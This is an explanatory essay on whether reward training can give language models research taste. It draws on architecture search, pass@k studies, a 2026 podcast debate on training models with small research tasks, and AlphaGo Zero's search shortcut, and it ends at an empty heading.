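# Whether reward training can give language models research taste

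## Research taste, reward training and search

Research taste is the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. When researchers exercise it, they have to commit time and money before anyone knows how the work will turn out. In a 1957 book excerpted in Brain Pickings' *On Scientific Taste* (2012), W. I. B. Beveridge described a flair for choosing profitable lines of investigation, and added that only the results can show how reliable a person's flair is.

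The question has become practical because language models now do much of the daily work of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company used its own models up to the spring of 2026, reports that the remaining human advantage is in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Developers can make a model better at a task by rewarding it for success, but it is less clear that they can give it research taste this way. Rewarding a model whenever it finds a better design for a neural network, for instance, might only make its trial and error more efficient.

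An example shows how the three parts of taste differ. Suppose a team has an image classifier that makes too many mistakes on photographs taken at night. Choosing the problem means deciding whether the network's design is at fault, since a month of redesign is wasted if the real trouble is a shortage of night photographs. Designing the experiment might mean swapping one block of the network for another and comparing the two versions. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) point out in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* that a new block can change the size of the network and with it the best learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the network), so a team that keeps the old rate may measure the wrong thing. Interpreting the result means judging whether, say, a drop in errors of half a percentage point is a real improvement or the luck of one training run, and whether it would hold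 in a network a hundred times larger.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste along the same lines and measures experimental taste, which means choosing experiments and interpreting their results once the problem is fixed. Nearly all the evidence on reward training concerns experimental taste, because a reward requires a score, and work can be scored only on a problem that someone has already chosen.

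### Neural architectures and the search for them

A neural network consists of many simple numerical operations containing adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Its architecture, which a designer normally settles before training begins, is the choice of operations and how they are connected. White, Safari and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search*, describe an architecture as a graph in which one-way connections join operations. The set of graphs that a program may choose from is its search space. Search spaces can be very large, and a popular one, NASNet, contains about 10^35 distinct architectures. The straightforward way to evaluate an architecture is to train it and count its errors on data held back from training.

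Small changes to a network's graph can reduce its error substantially. Jeong and colleagues started from a network with a test error of 45.08% on an image-classification task called Spherical. Their search program replaced the modules in two of the network's later stages and added a few normalisation and activation steps (operations that rescale the signal or transform it nonlinearly) near the beginning. The error dropped to 38.71%.

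Random search is the simplest way to look for such changes. The program draws architectures at random, trains each one and keeps the best. White and colleagues note that the best of k draws will on average be in about the top 100/k per cent of the space, which for a hundred draws is roughly the top 1 per cent. Evolutionary search builds on the architectures it has already trained. It begins with a random population, picks good members as parents, makes slightly altered copies of them, trains these offspring and discards the oldest or weakest members. The alterations can be entirely random. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018), they consist of reconnecting a random link or relabelling a random operation. The designs improve through selection, and no part of the procedure represents why one design beats another.

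A language model can replace the blind alteration and write the next architecture as code. The model is then the proposer, the component that suggests what to try next. Because it was trained on the research literature, its suggestions are far more sensible than random changes, but the outer loop of generating, testing and keeping the best can stay the same.

### What reward training does to a model

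A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its weights determine how probable each next token is. Pretraining sets those weights by making the model predict large amounts of existing text. Reward training, or reinforcement learning, comes afterwards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces its use on reasoning problems to three ideas: generating several attempts, evaluating them with an outside signal, and making the successful ones more probable. In mathematics, the outside signal can be a program that returns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

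In a common version, which *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) sets out, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem and the algorithm scores each attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failures less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. This matters for research because success is rare. When one proposal in 200 works, about 96% of groups of eight contain no success (0.995^8 ≈ 0.96).

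A graded reward eases this difficulty because it scores some failures higher than others. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, define the gain of a proposal as the error of a reference network minus the error of the modified one, so every proposal that runs gets a score. Cost is a harder problem. An execution reward, which comes from running the proposed experiment, requires training a network for every proposal. Lin and colleagues put a single run of a fairly small language model at 45 GPU-hours (hours on one specialised processor) and a modest course of reward training at 25,600 proposals. The total is 1,152,000 GPU-hours, or more than $16 million, which helps explain why experiments of this kind are few and mostly small.

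### Why a good result does not reveal judgement

Suppose each proposal works with probability p, independently of the others. All n proposals fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance of at least one success reaches one half at n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − p) trials, or roughly 0.69/p when p is small. If 1 proposal in 200 works, that takes about 138 trials. If 1 in 20 works, it takes about 14. A 95% chance takes about 600 and 60 trials. The ratio stays close to ten because, when p is small, the chance of success depends almost entirely on the product of n and p. Someone who sees only the winning design therefore can't tell whether it came from a proposer ten times better or a budget ten times larger.

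Anthropic's account includes a project it published in April 2026, in which its agents worked on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible outcomes, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in roughly a week. But the agents worked for 800 cumulative hours, so the two percentages don't show how much of their lead came from better ideas and how much from more attempts.

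The formula is an idealisation. Real proposals repeat one another. In the search runs that *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examines, about 30% of the lines of code that the language models added were identical to lines the same run had already deleted, so the effective number of trials was smaller than the nominal number. The formula also counts successes, whereas most research scores are graded. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026), a search for error-correcting codes for quantum computers, ten times as many random trials raised the total score by a factor of only 1.7. When returns diminish that fast, running more trials is a poor substitute for a better proposer, and a very high score is at least some evidence of a better proposer.

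### Five tests

Better evidence comes from five tests: an equal-budget comparison, the quality of the first proposal, predictions made in advance, transfer to new problems, and a comparison of the same model before and after reward training. Only the last can show whether research taste came from reward training, because a model could pass the other four with what it learned in pretraining.

An equal-budget test gives two proposers the same number of experiments, or the same computing time, and compares what they find. White and colleagues recommend comparing every new architecture-search method with random search, which has done surprisingly well. For language models, the natural baseline is repeated sampling from a plain model. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reports this comparison on nine mathematical problems, with $20 for each method.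 Repeated independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary system, on four problems. A second simple method, which showed the model some of its earlier working programs without selecting the best ones, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six, so the system's added complexity had contributed little.

The result of such a test can depend on the budget chosen and on outside help. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found a task on which the search strategy that did worst with one starting run did best with forty, so a comparison at a single budget can be misleading. Jaffe and Sherburn avoid part of this problem by measuring how much computing a model needs to reach a human expert's score. Gideoni and colleagues tested ShinkaEvolve on a circle-packing problem. With its usual prompt, which contains hints from experts, it reached the best known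 result in all three runs, but with a bare prompt it did so in only one of three. Whatever judgement made the difference came from the people who wrote the hints. An equal-budget win therefore shows that one proposer's suggestions were better under those conditions, but not where the advantage came from.

The quality of the first proposal, before any experiment has returned a result, is a more direct measure because trial and error within the run cannot explain it. A model may consider and reject many ideas in its reasoning before it proposes one, but doing that well without running anything is a large part of what people mean by judgement. Memory is the more serious rival explanation, because an excellent first architecture may be a published one that the model remembers. Jeong and colleagues guarded against this on some tasks by hiding the subject matter and giving the model only the shapes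 of the data and the measure of success, under a placeholder name.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether models can identify the best of their own ideas. Six models read seven recent papers, proposed five small experiments at a time and ranked them in advance. A separate agent then attempted every experiment. The models' first choices beat random picks at matching the experiment that a panel of auditing models valued most, but they were not shown to be better than the experiment each model had written down first. This is weak evidence for taste in ranking. It is not much evidence against the ideas themselves, since the auditors and novelty checkers judged 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new.

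Predicting an experiment's result before it runs tests the evaluator, the part of a researcher or model that estimates how good an idea is. In *Research Taste Exercises*, the AI researcher Chris Olah recommends that people train this way by comparing their expectations with the results when someone else tries an idea they have also had. Accurate forecasts can also make some experiments unnecessary. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), models that forecast outcomes using records of earlier experiments raised the best gain by 15.8% when they could select only a fixed number of experiments.

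However, a model that proposes only safe experiments will forecast their results correctly most of the time but learn little. In Kanke's data, results passed the models' own thresholds in 25% of the sound experiments from two of the models and 52% of those from two others, and much of the difference came from how strictly each model had defined success. A model may also be able to recognise a strong idea but unable to produce one.

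A learned search shortcut is a change in a model's weights that lets it find in fewer trials what once took many. The natural check on such a shortcut is transfer, meaning that skill gained on one set of problems carries over to problems or scales outside the training. A shortcut that only encodes which block works well on one dataset should fail on another. Transfer of search skill is different from transfer of a finished design. White and colleagues report that blocks found on small image collections typically work on large ones as well, but this is not evidence that the program that found them would search any better the next time. Transfer across scales needs its own check because most experiments use proxy tasks, which are small stand-ins for the full-scale problem. The method that Anthropic's agents found for supervising stronger models did not carry over cleanly to models of production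 size. Failure to transfer does not prove a total lack of judgement, since human taste is often confined to one field too.

The remaining comparison is between the same model before and after reward training. Pretraining is held fixed, so any difference must come from what followed. Researchers have used this comparison most in mathematics, with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that reward-trained models did better when k was small, but the original models caught up and overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example on 120 competition problems. Before training, a small model solved 10.3% of them in one attempt and 20.8% in four.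 After training, it solved 19.8% in one attempt, nearly as many as it had previously solved in four. With 256 attempts, the results were almost the same, at 61.6% before training and 61.4% after.

In terms of the formula above, training had raised p on problems the model could already solve now and then. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the usual reading of such curves: if the two meet at large k, training has mostly shifted probability among solutions the model could already reach, and if the trained model solves problems that the original never does, training has extended its reach. Even the first kind of gain would matter in research, where 256 attempts are impractical if each takes days of computing. Most people would say that a researcher who needs one experiment where a colleague needs four has taste.

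The comparison shows that training made a difference, but not what the difference consists of. Zhang and colleagues recovered 35% of the gain by forcing the untrained model to begin its answers with the word "Alright". Most of the rest came from later word choices that no simple rule they tried could reproduce. Training also made the openings less varied. In sixteen answers to the same problem, the original model produced 15.6 different openings on average, and the trained one produced 3.2. When a model that proposes ideas narrows in this way to a few safe types, it is called mode collapse, and it does more harm in research than in examinations.

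Lin and colleagues combined several of the tests. They compared a proposer before and after reward training on held-out problems in language-model design, running four proposals from each version on every problem. The training rewards came mostly from another model's predictions, which the team corrected with real experiments. On conventional language models, the average gain per proposal rose from −7.9 to +17.1 (in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of prediction error). The trained proposer's average was higher than the untrained proposer's best of four, +11.4. Part of the improvement came from information rather than skill, because the untrained proposer averaged +4.0 when its prompt contained the records of 300 past experiments. But when the team left a family of networks out of training, the trained proposer still averaged +53.7 on it, against +3.5 for the untrained one. Four proposals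 per problem are too few to tell whether the untrained proposer would have caught up by 256, as it did in mathematics.

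## The 2026 argument over training models on small research tasks

In August 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*) that companies could train models to do AI research much as they had trained them to do mathematics. Companies would build many small research tasks, each run in a sealed computing environment and scored by a program, and would reward a model for doing well on them. He said the skill would then transfer to research on the largest and most capable models.

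A typical contained task would be to train a language model about the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Engineers already compete at a very similar task, the NanoGPT speedrun. According to *Aster* (2026), entrants try to write the program that most quickly trains a language model on eight H100s to a cross-entropy loss below 3.28 on held-out web text. Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a model predicts each next token. At 3.28, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^3.28 ≈ 27 equally likely tokens. The first programs took 45 minutes, and by February 2026 the record was 95.2 seconds.

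Other contained tasks could involve training image classifiers or video generators, or implementing an algorithm that someone else has suggested. Patel also suggested building a network that gets better at a video game as it plays. Greenblatt presumes that companies already do some such training, and published work supports this. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) describes a system in which a language model automatically turns public datasets into research tasks, and *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) applies reward training to the speedrun.

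Greenblatt would supplement the small tasks with short fine-tuning runs on much larger models and a small number of full-scale experiments. Companies could also train a model on the real research it does for them. When one of its experiments went well, they could convert it into a new training task or directly reinforce the reasoning that led to it. Greenblatt expects the transfer to be "pretty good, but not amazing".

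### Why small tasks might be enough

Greenblatt thinks machine learning suits reward training even better than mathematics does in some ways, one being that partial success is visible. A mathematician often can't tell how close a proof is, whereas someone trying to halve the time a network takes to reach a given loss can see when they are halfway there. For example, the speedrun environment in *Progress over Points* (2025) records the loss and the average time per step at chosen points during a run, and which parts of the code are slowest. These measurements make a finely graded reward possible.

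Partial scores can also mislead. A higher learning rate can give a network a worse loss midway through training but a better one at the end, so a language model that reacts to partial scores may learn to abandon good ideas. Knowing when to ignore a partial score is part of experimental taste, and a model can learn this from a small research task only if the reward depends on the final result.

Greenblatt next claims that improvements in machine learning usually stack, meaning that two good changes to a training recipe tend to keep their benefits when combined. If ten changes each cut training time by 5%, together they cut it by about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). In the speedrun, stacked improvements cut training time from 45 minutes to 95.2 seconds, but the early AI contributions were small. *Aster* lists gains from three AI systems of 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%. The last was Aster's own, a saving of 1.6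 seconds that came mainly from using memory more efficiently. It would take about 200 improvements of that size to match the full reduction. Some of the human contributions were more fundamental. Muon, a new optimiser (the rule that turns a network's errors into changes of its weights), came out of the contest and was later used to train Kimi K2, a large Chinese model. This is good evidence that small experiments can yield findings that matter at scale, but it doesn't show that the skill of making such findings transfers too.

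When small gains stack reliably, the proposal becomes more promising as a way to make progress but less so as a way to teach taste, because a model can do well by trying many modest changes and keeping the ones that help. A reward for the total gain does not distinguish this kind of search from judgement.

Patel most resisted the claim that machine learning is a shallow field. His counterexample was scaling laws, which describe how a network's loss falls predictably as its size, training data and computing power grow. To find them, a researcher has to think to ask how best to divide computing power between a bigger network and more data, design a set of training runs to find out, and work out how to plot the results. The benefit comes much later, when someone uses the laws to train a better large model. A task that rewards a lower loss on one small network gives no credit for this work.

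Greenblatt replied that scaling laws take little time to explain, whereas the deepest ideas in mathematics take years of study to appreciate. He also saw a continuum between solving problems and founding fields. Models had already found constructions and ways of looking at a problem that were new in a small way, which he called "baby's first new theory", and he expected them to move further along the continuum. But an idea that takes five minutes to explain can still take a field years to find. Patel made the related point that the easy ideas may have run out by 2030. Greenblatt agreed that this could be right, but suspected that even then research would consist mostly of building complicated infrastructure and having good intuitions about experiments.

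Greenblatt's central claim is that models are held back less by a lack of deep insight than by a lack of taste about experimental detail. This taste is a feeling for which training approaches will work, what the settings should be and what is probably going wrong. His example is training models to reason step by step. He thinks researchers could probably have got interesting results in mathematics by applying reward training to GPT-3, a model from 2020, if they had scaled the method up and got the details right. Patel asked why the many people trying to get models to reason in 2022 had not done it sooner. Greenblatt answered that bugs had slowed them down, and that plentiful computing later made up for a lot of imperfect settings.

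If that history is right, contained tasks exercise the scarce skill, because bad settings and bugs spoil small runs too. But the history also implies that computing power can substitute for taste, so it is hard to say how much faster the field would have moved with better taste alone. Greenblatt said current models could match mediocre machine-learning researchers, but that being mediocre at this kind of research is not very helpful.

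### Transfer to frontier work

When Patel asked which part of AI research is hardest to verify, Greenblatt named decisions about large experiments. A company gets only a few tries at the largest scale, so a model cannot make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas. With five attempts, the model needs about a 13% chance of success on each to have an even chance of at least one success.

Greenblatt suggested several ways around the difficulty. Companies can develop better methods for predicting large runs from small ones, and do more of their work on smaller models so that they get more rounds. They can also plant a subtle bug in a training recipe and reward a model for finding it, since such bugs are a common reason large runs fail. That still leaves choosing which large experiments to run and how to set them up with little evidence. He thought models might struggle most with this, though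 he expected skills from the other tasks to transfer well enough to make them good at it.

In September, Patel discussed the argument with three researchers who train models. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he asked them to suppose that superintelligence had not arrived by 2036 and to name the most likely technical reason. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a world in which models become extremely good at everything that people turn into a benchmark or training environment, but a persistent gap between those environments and real work blocks everything else. Millidge thought this unlikely because reward training already generalises in practice.

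The published evidence mostly supports that reply. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that reward-trained agents generalised well to new tasks in a familiar environment, and that training in several environments substantially improved transfer to unfamiliar ones. This favours Greenblatt's plan to train on many different tasks over training on one speedrun for a long time.

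*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) comes closer to research work. It describes how Kimi K2.7 Code, an open Chinese model, was trained with rewards on 1,700 expert-built programming tasks. The model then improved on all six benchmarks in the study, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. On one of them, SWE-Marathon, it solved 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1, which is encouraging, though the number of tasks is small. The researchers also read pairs of attempts to see what had changed. The original model tended to lose track of requirements, test too narrowly, break things that had worked and check its results against weak standards. The trained model implemented the whole specification, and when a task had no reliable standard for checking the answer, it built one. The researchers concluded that "a way of finishing work" had transferred, since the model already had most of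 the relevant knowledge before training.

Those are good habits for an experimenter, but most concern carrying out a task rather than choosing one. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* is more relevant to choice. Models given knowledge from earlier experiments in other research environments picked better experiments in a new one. The best gain rose by 11.6%, about three-quarters of the improvement from knowledge gathered in the same environment. So lessons about which experiments work carry over to some extent. The researchers supplied this knowledge without retraining the models, so the result leaves open whether reward training would instil it as well.

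Current models are still some way from the goal. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on 45 tasks from AI research and development. The agents had to choose experiments, interpret the results and produce improvements that held up on a hidden test. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score. On pre-training tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%. The scale is harsh because the best possible score can be a loss of zero, which no model can reach when predicting human text. The scores are a better measure of how much room for improvement is left than of how the models compare with human researchers, and they don't isolate what reward training contributed.

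### Known goals and open-ended science

Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the company Baseten, doubted that the right tasks could exist for the most important kind of research. 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account and partial transcript of the September discussion, reports that O'Neill divided research into two kinds. In one, the researcher optimises a clearly stated goal. The other is open-ended science, which changes a field's direction and has a goal that nobody can specify in advance. O'Neill's example of the second kind was the origin of the GPT models. While the AI company DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games, Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, chose to train a network to predict the next token of large amounts of text, though no existing score pointed to that choice.

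Patel raised a similar worry. In 2014 nobody would have thought to optimise the NanoGPT speedrun, and there may be another such goal today that AI would not foresee. A company's revenue might eventually reveal it, but revenue is a very slow signal. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, remembered that some people in OpenAI's early days expected next-token prediction to fail because the important parts of language made up such a small share of the loss that noise would drown them out. Their argument was sensible but wrong. The episode supports O'Neill's view, since choosing the measure that everyone now optimises was once a contested judgement. It also shows that good researchers lacked this kind of taste, so a model could match them without always choosing the right goals.

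Cindy Wu, a critic on the social network X, objected that improving on a metric first requires somebody to define one that models cannot game, and that this is most of the work of building general AI. In November, Patel (2026) replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good metrics already exist. Loss on held-out text is the basis of progress in pretraining, and other measures do not depend on any particular method: how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether a system that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. He added that real advances tend to show up on many measures at once. The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, began as a way to improve translation and also helped with text and image generation.

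This answers Wu better than it answers O'Neill. Tests like these could detect a new kind of learning system once somebody had built it, but they would give little guidance during its development, because almost every early attempt would score near zero. The advantage Greenblatt described, that partial progress is visible, therefore applies to the speedrun but much less to the sort of discovery O'Neill had in mind.

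Millidge saw a similar difficulty in sustaining the process. An AI system that improved itself would have to propose a goal, pursue it, judge the result and propose another, for a long time without going off course. People find this natural, but Millidge warned that it may be among the hardest things for AI to reproduce.

### Weak judgement as a bottleneck

Schulman's own answer to the question about 2036 was that models' weakest abilities limit what their strong ones can achieve. A model can write far more code than a person without making a researcher a hundred times more productive, because it has worse judgement in places or cannot check its own work well enough. If coding takes 80% of a project's time and a model makes it instantaneous, the project goes five times as fast, and further improvement in coding cannot make it any faster.

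Greenblatt had already answered this point in August, saying that taste and intuition were improving along with everything else and were "not complete garbage". The two differ less than they seem to. According to 张, Schulman expected AI to surpass the best human experts in all cognitive work within three to four years, and considered AI research one of the easier targets because so much of it is code and mathematics. He also expected researchers to become ten times more productive within two years. O'Neill gave five to ten years for the same milestone, because the bottleneck in O'Neill's own work was taking in information and deciding which experiment to run next.

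Schulman also said that reward training makes models reuse the same themes and character names when they write fiction. If it has a similar effect on research proposals, the result would be mode collapse, and there are already hints of this in comparisons in mathematics.

### Learning to execute without learning to choose

Another objection is that reward training, even if it works, does so only through the choices the model itself makes. The update acts on the tokens the model wrote, not on the prompt, so if the prompt states the problem, choosing the problem is not part of the rewarded behaviour. A model that is always given its problems should therefore learn to carry out research but not to choose what to study.

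On the same view, pretraining makes this worse because the model predicts text that other people wrote and has no influence over what it reads next. Reward training comes after the network has already taken shape, so it mostly refines what is there. The remedy would be to let a model direct whole projects, from the question to the result, as early in training as possible. A classic experiment illustrates the idea. Two kittens had the same visual surroundings, but one walked around while the other rode in a small carriage that the first one pulled, and only the one that walked learned to guide its movements by sight. The analogy is suggestive, but choosing a research problem is very different from learning to coordinate paws.

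The argument is right about the update, but its implications are narrower than they first seem. The speedrun fixes the goal, but the model still decides what to change, which idea to try first and what to make of a disappointing run, and the reward affects all of those decisions. So even if the argument holds, contained tasks can train experimental taste, which is what Greenblatt says models are missing. The boundary between pursuing a set goal and choosing a question is also blurred, since a model that stops tuning the learning rate to investigate why the loss keeps jumping has picked a small research question of its own. Practice at picking small questions may or may not make a model better at picking large ones.

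Training also affects more than the behaviour that earns the reward, because a model uses the same weights for many purposes. Schulman observed that models have generalised from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, and that nobody had much reason to expect this. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, models choose better experiments after receiving knowledge from other environments, so they gain some judgement without acting, much as people acquire a good deal of taste by reading.

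Even so, current models show roughly the pattern we would expect if the agency argument were right. The best ones now choose experiments on fixed problems more efficiently than the human experts Jaffe and Sherburn recruited. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. The physicist Antoine Tilloy has a similar impression from daily use. He writes in *The short age of dragon riders* (2026) that the best public models carry out a clear goal beautifully but are worse than the best researchers at coming up with good questions, though he doesn't expect this to last.

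Neither observation shows that a lack of agency is the cause. Companies have few ways to score a research question, so they have probably trained models less on questions than on execution by every method, including examples and human feedback. That alone could produce the same pattern. The comparison with published work is also demanding, because a leading scholar's published questions have survived a long selection process. A proper test of the argument would train two copies of a model on the same amount of research, assign problems to one and let the other choose its own, and then compare how well each chooses new ones.

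### Patel's position in November

By then Patel had changed his mind about how soon superintelligence would arrive. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. Models had settled hundreds of important open questions, and in the autumn one had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward.

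He did not conclude that the models had acquired research taste. He quoted the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that there is very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions, and replied that they had solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He thought the gap mattered in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand their subject as well as settle conjectures. AI companies mainly want recipes that work, so he thought solving a long list of well-defined problems would be far more valuable in machine learning than in mathematics. He noted that the last fifteen years of progress had not needed much new theory, and reported the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier than they did.

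In August Patel doubted that contained tasks would give models the judgement to make a discovery like scaling laws. In November he argued that AI research could speed up enormously even if these tasks never did. His later argument relies on persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields, which are advantages in search, so it could be correct without settling whether reward training produces taste.

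Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and network architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text, as Greenblatt had said in August. Machine-learning researchers do this work without expertise in any other field. Rewarding a model only for finding better architectures would therefore train it on the smaller of the two sources of progress.

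Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepted much of the same evidence but drew a more modest conclusion. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to be superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years. He predicts that experiments will become far easier but that the resulting models will not be dramatically different in nature. If engineering becomes easier, good ideas become more valuable relative to good execution, so a lack of taste limits progress more. Patel thinks that having many competent experiments that are easy to run largely removes this limit.

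### What each side would predict

All sides can explain why today's models design studies better than they choose questions, but they disagree about what further training will do. If Greenblatt is right, a model rewarded only on small tasks should make better decisions about large experiments of a kind it has never run, and more varied tasks should broaden the improvement. The model should also get better at choosing problems, though more slowly, even without being rewarded for that.

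If the agency argument is right, more training on assigned problems will barely change how well models choose problems. A model that chose its own problems during training will also become better at choosing new ones than an otherwise identical model that did not, even if the two remain equally good at assigned work. Greenblatt's account gives no reason to expect that difference. If Millidge's gap is real, scores will rise quickly in each new training environment, but the same models will contribute little more to a company's actual research.

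O'Neill's distinction implies that models will steadily produce gains on known measures but won't come up with a new goal as important as next-token prediction. A model that proposed such a goal unprompted, and was right, would be strong evidence against this. Patel's November forecast doesn't depend on a model doing so. It would be wrong if models became excellent at well-defined machine-learning problems and general progress still did not speed up much.

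## AlphaGo Zero: training a network to need less search

The clearest known case of a learned search shortcut comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. A player often has hundreds of legal moves, and it may not be clear whether a move was good until much later in the game. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. That version and earlier ones had started by learning from thousands of human games. Google DeepMind (2017) then announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself.

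### The training loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single neural network with two outputs. Given a position, the network produces a list of probabilities p, one for each possible move, and a number v between −1 and +1 that estimates whether the player to move will win. The first output acts as a proposer and the second as an evaluator. Both are useless at the start because the network's weights are random.

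The improvement comes from Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that looks ahead along promising lines of play. Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q + k × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average score of the positions that the search has reached through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The total counts visits to all moves from the same position, and k is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second part of the sum is large when P is high and N is low, so the search first tries moves that the network rates as probable, then returns more often to those that have led to high scores. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network scores it, and the program updates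 the averages of the moves that led there.

The program then turns the visit counts into move probabilities, π. If the network gave a move a probability of only 5%, but the search spent 60% of its visits there because the positions beyond it scored well, the move's probability in π is 60%. The program uses π to choose its move and plays the game to the end. It then records the result, z, as +1 for positions where the eventual winner was to move and −1 for the others.

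Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the forecast. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term is a cross-entropy, the sum of −π log p over all moves, which is smallest when p equals π. The move in the example contributes 0.6 × −ln 0.05 ≈ 1.80, and raising the network's probability to 60% would reduce that to 0.31. This term creates the shortcut by training the network to suggest immediately what it took the search 1,600 simulations to find. The last term is a small constant times the sum of the squares of all the weights, and it discourages the network from fitting the training games too closely.

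In the next round, the search starts from better suggestions and relies on better scores, so it finds stronger moves and gives the network a new target.

### How strong the network was without search

The first run took about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it won a match against that version by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. With search, this version had an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. When the network played its most probable move without any lookahead, its rating was 3,055.

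That second figure is close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that used tree search and 176 graphics processors to beat the European champion in 2015. The bare network played nearly as well as that earlier program without searching at all. The ratings imply that it would win a little over a third of games between them.

Without search, the network was still 2,130 Elo points weaker than with it. By the usual Elo formula, a player that far behind should win about one game in 200,000. Even after 29 million games, the network's judgement was far from replacing search. But the gap is not due to search alone, because the search uses the network at every step and would achieve little with random weights, whereas good judgement made each simulation more useful. By analogy, a language model with trained research taste could still depend heavily on running experiments, and expecting it to do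 without them would be too strict.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network did, yet AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of its own training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human players learn early. Reward training therefore produced judgement that imitating experts had not, though the experiment tested this only in Go.

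### How much search training can replace

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search a given amount of training can replace. He used AlphaZero, a more general version of the same method, to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. He trained about 200 networks, varying their size and training time, and then had them play on a 9 × 9 board with search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

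With ten times as much computation in training, an agent could play equally well using about one-fifteenth of the search computation. An agent that needed 225 units of search computation per move would need about 15 with ten times the training and about 1 with a hundred times. Search can't be reduced further once the tree contains a single position, because the agent is then relying on the network alone.

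The result surprised Jones, who had expected search to need much less compute than training. A search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all positions. But training happens once, while search uses compute on every move, so replacing search with training is most worthwhile when an agent will face many similar decisions. This would suit a company that runs thousands of similar experiments, but a researcher with one unusual problem may do better to use the compute for trials.

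Jones also found that an agent with twice its opponent's computing won about two-thirds of the time. The odds would be the same if each player drew as many random numbers as it had units of computing, and the highest number won. He thought this might be a coincidence, but it could also mean that skill at Hex amounts to having a larger pool of strategies to choose from. Performance rose smoothly, without the jumps that might mark a key insight.

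### Sampled reasoning in place of tree search

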